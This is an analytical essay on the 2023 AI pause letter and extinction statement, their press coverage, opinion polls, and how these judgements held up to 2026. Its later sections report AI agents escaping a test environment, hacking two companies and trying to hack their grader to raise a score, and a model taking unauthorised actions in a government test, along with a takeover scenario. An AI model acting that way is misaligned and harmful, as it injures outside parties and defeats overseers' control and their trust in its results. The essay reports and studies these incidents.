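Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* centred on that objection. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker also thought it distracted the public and regulators from present harms, including the climate effects of AI's resource use. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the company heads were "essentially saying 'hold me back!'" He called this a form of bluffing that hid their products' faults while they increased their control of the industry, but he also told the magazine in an email that most of them "mean well".

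Popular Science also included a reply from Hendrycks, who again argued for attention to both kinds of risk and compared the signatories to the atomic scientists who had warned about their own inventions. His reply shows that a person can hold both concerns, but it doesn't address Baker's claim about how the public and regulators would use their limited attention.

Roose's report for *The New York Times* fell between the other two. Like Vincent, he described the sceptics without naming any, and he gave them a single paragraph. They thought AI was too immature to threaten humanity's existence and worried more about biased or incorrect answers. Unlike Vincent, he pointed out that company leaders were warning of grave risks from technology they were "furiously racing to build". He also noted that researchers sometimes stopped short of explaining how AI would cause such large disruptions.

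Roose also reported that Altman supported government licences for the makers of the largest models. In a blog post the week before, Altman and two colleagues had called for cooperation among the leading developers, more technical research and an international safety organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Signing the extinction statement did not commit him to any action.

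Altman's response to the European Union's AI Act gave the critics better evidence. On 25 May, The Verge's *OpenAI says it could ‘cease operating’ in the EU* covered his "many concerns" about the act, which would require OpenAI to disclose details of its training methods and data sources. Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors had asked for much the same disclosure in March. Altman said OpenAI would try to comply and would leave the European market if it could not, though he softened this a day later. Within a week of objecting to rules that would bind his existing products, he signed the extinction statement, which warned about future ones.

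Altman's conduct is what one would expect if talk of extinction were a way of steering regulation towards the distant future, or if he sincerely thought that stronger models were the main danger and that the European rules were badly drafted. His conduct alone can't settle which it was. The charge of self-interest is weaker against Hinton, who had just left the industry, and against the many academics who signed.

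The Verge's short posts were blunter than its news reports. *From ChatGPT to Gemini*, a running collection of the site's AI coverage by Peters, Patel and colleagues, includes an early July post by Richard Lawler headlined "OpenAI is hyping the risks of future superintelligent AI again". Lawler attributes to OpenAI's critics the view that such talk is "a rhetorical feint" meant to distract lawmakers with "sci-fi scenarios", but the headline presents the hype as fact. He added that installations of the ChatGPT and Bing apps had fallen by 38 percent in June, and wondered whether students were on holiday or the AI trend had already peaked.

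Other posts in the collection treated present harms as ordinary news. Adi Robertson reported that two lawyers who had submitted fake case law from ChatGPT had to pay a $5,000 fine and write to every real judge named in the invented cases. Wes Davis covered six workers who trained Google's Bard for a subcontractor and lost their jobs on 31 May, the day after the extinction statement came out. They had said that their poor working conditions could make the chatbot dangerous. Their union later said they had been reinstated with back pay. The workers' complaint linked labour conditions to product safety, two subjects that the public argument about AI risk tended to separate.

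### The Verge's poll

For The Verge's *Hope, fear, and AI*, researchers at Vox Media and the consultancy The Circus surveyed more than 2,000 US adults, chosen to represent the country's online population. Thirty-eight percent agreed that AI will wipe out human civilisation, and 76 percent agreed that AI development needs regulations and laws.

The accompanying article mentions the "risk of extinction" and suggests that experts who warn of it will find "more than a few" people in agreement. But the researchers conducted the survey in April, before Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement, so the answers cannot be a reaction to either. The publicity around the pause letter may have influenced the answers, but there is no way to tell without an earlier round of the same survey.

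Other pollsters got very different figures that spring. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 4,415 US adults in May, and 61 percent said AI could threaten humanity's future. The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 adults in April and compared its results with those of a recent YouGov poll.

| Poll, spring 2023 | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI could threaten humanity's future | 61% agreed |
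| YouGov | Likelihood that AI causes human extinction, no time limit | 17% very likely, 27% somewhat likely |
| The Verge | AI will wipe out human civilisation | 38% agreed |
| Rethink Priorities | Likelihood that AI causes human extinction within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities | The same within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |

Much of the variation probably comes from the wording. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of disaster can consistently say that AI could threaten humanity and deny that it will wipe out civilisation. A time limit lowers the figure further because it excludes people who expect the disaster later. The samples and methods also differed, so wording may not explain the whole gap. A later Reuters/Ipsos poll, which Futurism reported, used another wording and found that 47 percent thought AI was bad for humanity.

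There are other reasons to be cautious about the 38 percent. The Verge published the share who agreed with the statement but not the shares who disagreed or had no opinion. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, particularly on unfamiliar subjects, and 43 percent of The Verge's respondents had never heard of ChatGPT. Rethink Priorities warned of the same problem in its own surveys, saying that some answers might be "pseudo-opinions", which people form on the spot when asked.

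Rethink Priorities also provided a better test of the extinction statement. On 2 and 3 June, a few days after the statement was published, it showed the sentence to 2,407 US adults and estimated that 59 percent of the population agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 15 percent, and the most common answer was about 1 percent. Many people therefore wanted the risk to be a global priority while thinking it unlikely, which is reasonable. In the April survey, only 4 percent had picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, against 42 percent for nuclear war and 8 percent for a pandemic, the two dangers that the Center for AI Safety named alongside AI in the statement.

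The two surveys used the same question about everyday worry, which allows a rough comparison before and after the statement. The share of people who worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all was 72 percent in April and 68 percent in June. A person picked at random from the June survey would be more worried than one picked from the April survey about 52 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The statement, Hinton's resignation and the publicity around them had therefore changed everyday worry very little, at least by early June.

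The Verge suggested that expecting AI to destroy civilisation might explain why "more people are worried than not", but its own figures are more mixed. Asked about AI's impact on society, 29 percent of respondents were more anxious than excited, 21 percent were more excited, and 32 percent were equally both. Respondents also expected more familiar problems. 68 percent predicted threats to privacy and 63 percent predicted job losses. In Rethink Priorities' April survey, worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good overall than with expecting it to cause extinction, so jobs and privacy may well have worried people more than the end of civilisation.

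The support for regulation is firmer, because it appeared in several surveys with different questions. Rethink Priorities found that 70 percent wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, though a Monmouth University poll in January had found only 55 percent in favour of a similar proposal. Support for a pause ranged from 58 to 61 percent in YouGov's versions of the question. It was 51 percent, with 25 percent opposed, when Rethink Priorities told people that some technology leaders disagreed with the idea. The Verge's respondents were agreeing to much vaguer laws, with no stated content or cost. The article acknowledged that some of the specific rules they liked would be hard to enforce, including a requirement to train AI models on fact-checked data, which 76 percent supported.

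## July 2023 to December 2026: how the coverage's judgements have held up

Events in the first months supported James Vincent's forecast that the pause letter was unlikely to change AI research. On 10 May 2023, six weeks after his report, Google announced that it was already training Gemini, a model it later promoted as better than GPT-4 on most standard tests. In July Elon Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, introduced his own AI company, xAI.

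Journalists later agreed with Vincent. In October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, The Decoder wrote in *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* that the 2023 letter "had no impact on the pace of the industry". Semafor also noted in *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) that Silicon Valley had not heeded the letter.

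In interviews and questionnaires, 37 experts explained why they had signed the letter. Most agreed with its spirit, but many had neither expected nor advocated a pause, and many were not mainly worried about existential risk. Some hoped to give cautious developers a public reason to slow down. Others wanted to push regulators to act faster, or to correct the public picture of AI as either a miracle or a doomsday machine. Thirty-seven people are a tiny share of more than 30,000 signatories, and experts who agree to an interview may differ from the rest. But if their motives were at all common, the lack of a pause is a poor measure of the letter's success, and the letter's effect on politics is a better one.

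### The pauses of 2026

More than three years later, two of the leading companies did stop some training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that OpenAI had paused for two weeks and Anthropic for several weeks. In November, Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, until January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the delay, and Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, gave its length.

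| Pause | Who | What stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested in March 2023 | All key developers | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | Some training | Two weeks |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| From November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

The summer pauses followed accidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a closed test environment and reached the internet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the agents then hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause. Anthropic paused after two incidents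 of its own. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Some people in the industry also credited a July letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing down. None of these explanations involves the 2023 letter.

The 2023 signatories had also asked for outside verification and the participation of every key developer, and the pauses had neither. Each company in 2026 chose its own dates and scope, and outsiders learned of the summer pauses from the companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry still needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic's newest rule has a similar limit. The company now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help improve the next one, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the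 law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh. Anthropic probably waits less than that because it fears rivals, as the 2023 signatories did when they insisted on including everyone.

Vincent's prediction was right about the conditions he described, but those conditions have changed. Altman, who had mocked the pause letter in April 2023, told reporters in July 2026 that he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace" AI development. In September, he and Musk supported Amodei's call for slower progress, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*.

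Amodei (2026) doesn't think this vindicates the pause letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because developers would have had little use for the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so he compares studying them for signs of future danger to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are a "gold mine" for such research, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also distinguishes pacing from a halt, since training would continue while companies took longer to test and safeguard their models.

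This is a reasonable objection to a pause for safety research, but it is less convincing against the rest of the 2023 proposal, because governments could have started tracking computing power and designing inspections without a dangerous model to study. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' July 2026 letter, says the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of development across the industry. Those tools would have been useful by 2026, though six months in 2023 might not have been enough to produce them. Amodei also has an interest in the answer, since his company was among those that kept training.

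### What politicians took up

Vincent's other forecast, that opposition to fast releases might reach legislators, came true within three weeks. On 17 April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act published a reply to the pause letter. They disagreed with some of its more alarming claims but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention. They asked Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a world summit.

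In her State of the Union speech on 13 September 2023, von der Leyen read the extinction statement aloud to the European Parliament and proposed an international panel on AI like the one that assesses climate science. In November the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

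Some of the rules that followed resemble the Future of Life Institute's proposals. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Both thresholds use the measure the institute had suggested in its FAQs. Neither obliges anyone to stop training, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

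It is hard to say how much of this the two documents caused. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and ChatGPT would have attracted lawmakers' attention without either document. The evidence of influence is strongest where politicians responded to a document by name or repeated its words, as the twelve members and von der Leyen did. Those politicians took up the warning much more readily than the call for a pause.

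In July 2023, after the complaint against GPT-4, the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of OpenAI, a step Adi Robertson had said would be a major escalation. The agency asked about false statements ChatGPT had made about real people and about the bug that exposed users' data. The complainants had most wanted the agency to stop OpenAI from releasing new models, but it did not.

By September 2026 American politicians in both parties were talking about extinction. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg also cautioned that a warning can spread because people see others repeating it, whether or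 not it is true. The number of politicians who now discuss extinction is therefore evidence about the politics of AI, but weak evidence about the size of the danger.

### Driverless cars and the limits of AI

The sceptics in Vincent's May 2023 report asked how AI could match every other human accomplishment if it could not drive a car. That premise was already shaky, because Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, had carried paying passengers in the Phoenix suburbs without a driver since 2020. Vincent's statement that self-driving cars were "still far from a reality" was fair only if he meant cars that could go anywhere.

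Events over the next few years partly supported both sides. In August 2023 California allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. In October a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along the street, and the state suspended the company's permits. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service in December 2024. Waymo kept expanding, and in February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Driverless taxis are now an ordinary way to get around parts of several cities, but Waymo's cars still work only within areas the company has chosen and mapped, and building a car that can drive wherever a person can is harder.

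AI systems overtook most people at other things before reaching that goal. In July 2024 a Google DeepMind system solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, and finished one point short of a gold medal. A year later models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five, enough for gold. Such systems have since moved on to research mathematics. Mathematics suits AI much better than driving does in some respects. A model can practise on millions of problems, a checker can often verify an answer at once, and a wrong attempt injures nobody. A car has to cope with rare events on real streets, where one mistake may kill someone.

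The mathematics results remove one reason to think AI would stay too weak to be dangerous, but they don't show that it will cause extinction. A system can be good at proving theorems without having access to weapons or infrastructure, or any goal that conflicts with people's. The results also leave open whether anyone could control a stronger system.

The Hugging Face breach bears more directly on control. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and Amodei says they also tried to hack the program that was grading them. He thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, though the actual damage was small. According to Nolan, Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to examine the breach, described the agents as seeking a higher score and did not find a longer-term scheme. That is somewhat reassuring, but the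 2023 warnings didn't depend on AI plotting, since a system that will break into other people's computers for a test score is already hard to control.

### Whether extinction crowded out present harms

For some time nobody properly tested the AI ethics researchers' objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich then did so in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), using three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, such as bias and misinformation, or emphasised its benefits. Then they asked how concerned people were about different risks.

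The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about the immediate harms. This fits The Verge's poll of April 2023, in which far more people expected job losses and threats to privacy than the end of civilisation.

The experiments had enough participants that the researchers would probably have noticed a substantial fall in concern, so the result is strong evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that a frightened public forgets about bias. But participants answered soon after reading a few headlines, and they didn't have to choose between the two worries, as a regulator with a small staff or an editor with one front page does. Dylan Baker had been worried about regulators as well as the public, and the experiments tested only the public. Emma Hoes worded the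 finding carefully in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

The record of governments is mixed. Civil society groups complained that the Bletchley Park summit concentrated on distant dangers, and Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, asked in a London speech during the summit whether a faulty algorithm that cost an old man his health cover was not existential for him. The AI Act, however, covers both distant and present risks. It sets rules for the most powerful models and bans some forms of predictive policing, one of the present harms Vincent listed in May 2023. European legislators were finishing the act while von der Leyen was quoting the extinction statement, and they kept those bans. But they had started on present harms years earlier, so the act is weaker evidence about governments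 that start from the fear of extinction.

The signatories' own views are also hard to fit with a strict division between the two camps. The 37 who explained their reasons worried about convincing falsehoods, rapid job losses and the power of a few companies, and some mentioned the working conditions of people who label training data. Emily Bender and her co-authors had raised most of these problems in their reply to the letter.

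Anger about AI's present effects may even have made people more willing to listen to warnings about its future, the opposite of what the critics had predicted. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's warning reached so many people partly because Americans were already angry about data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 percent said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity prices. The only evidence for a link is that the anger and the warning came in the same year.

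### The charge of hype

Richard Lawler suggested in July 2023 that interest in AI might have peaked, which has not held up well. In October 2025 Altman said 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

Later events give mixed evidence on his charge that OpenAI was hyping the risks of superintelligence. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control superintelligent systems and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His departure suggests that at least some of the people issuing warnings meant them, but OpenAI's treatment of the team supports the critics who doubted that the company would act on its own warnings.

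Later statements from inside the companies also suggest that the warnings were sincere. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. A colleague, Samuel Marks, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Such remarks seem unlikely to help sell a product, particularly with Anthropic about to offer its shares to the public. But sincere people can be wrong, and they can favour remedies that suit their employer. Amodei's plan, for example, is meant to allow more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".
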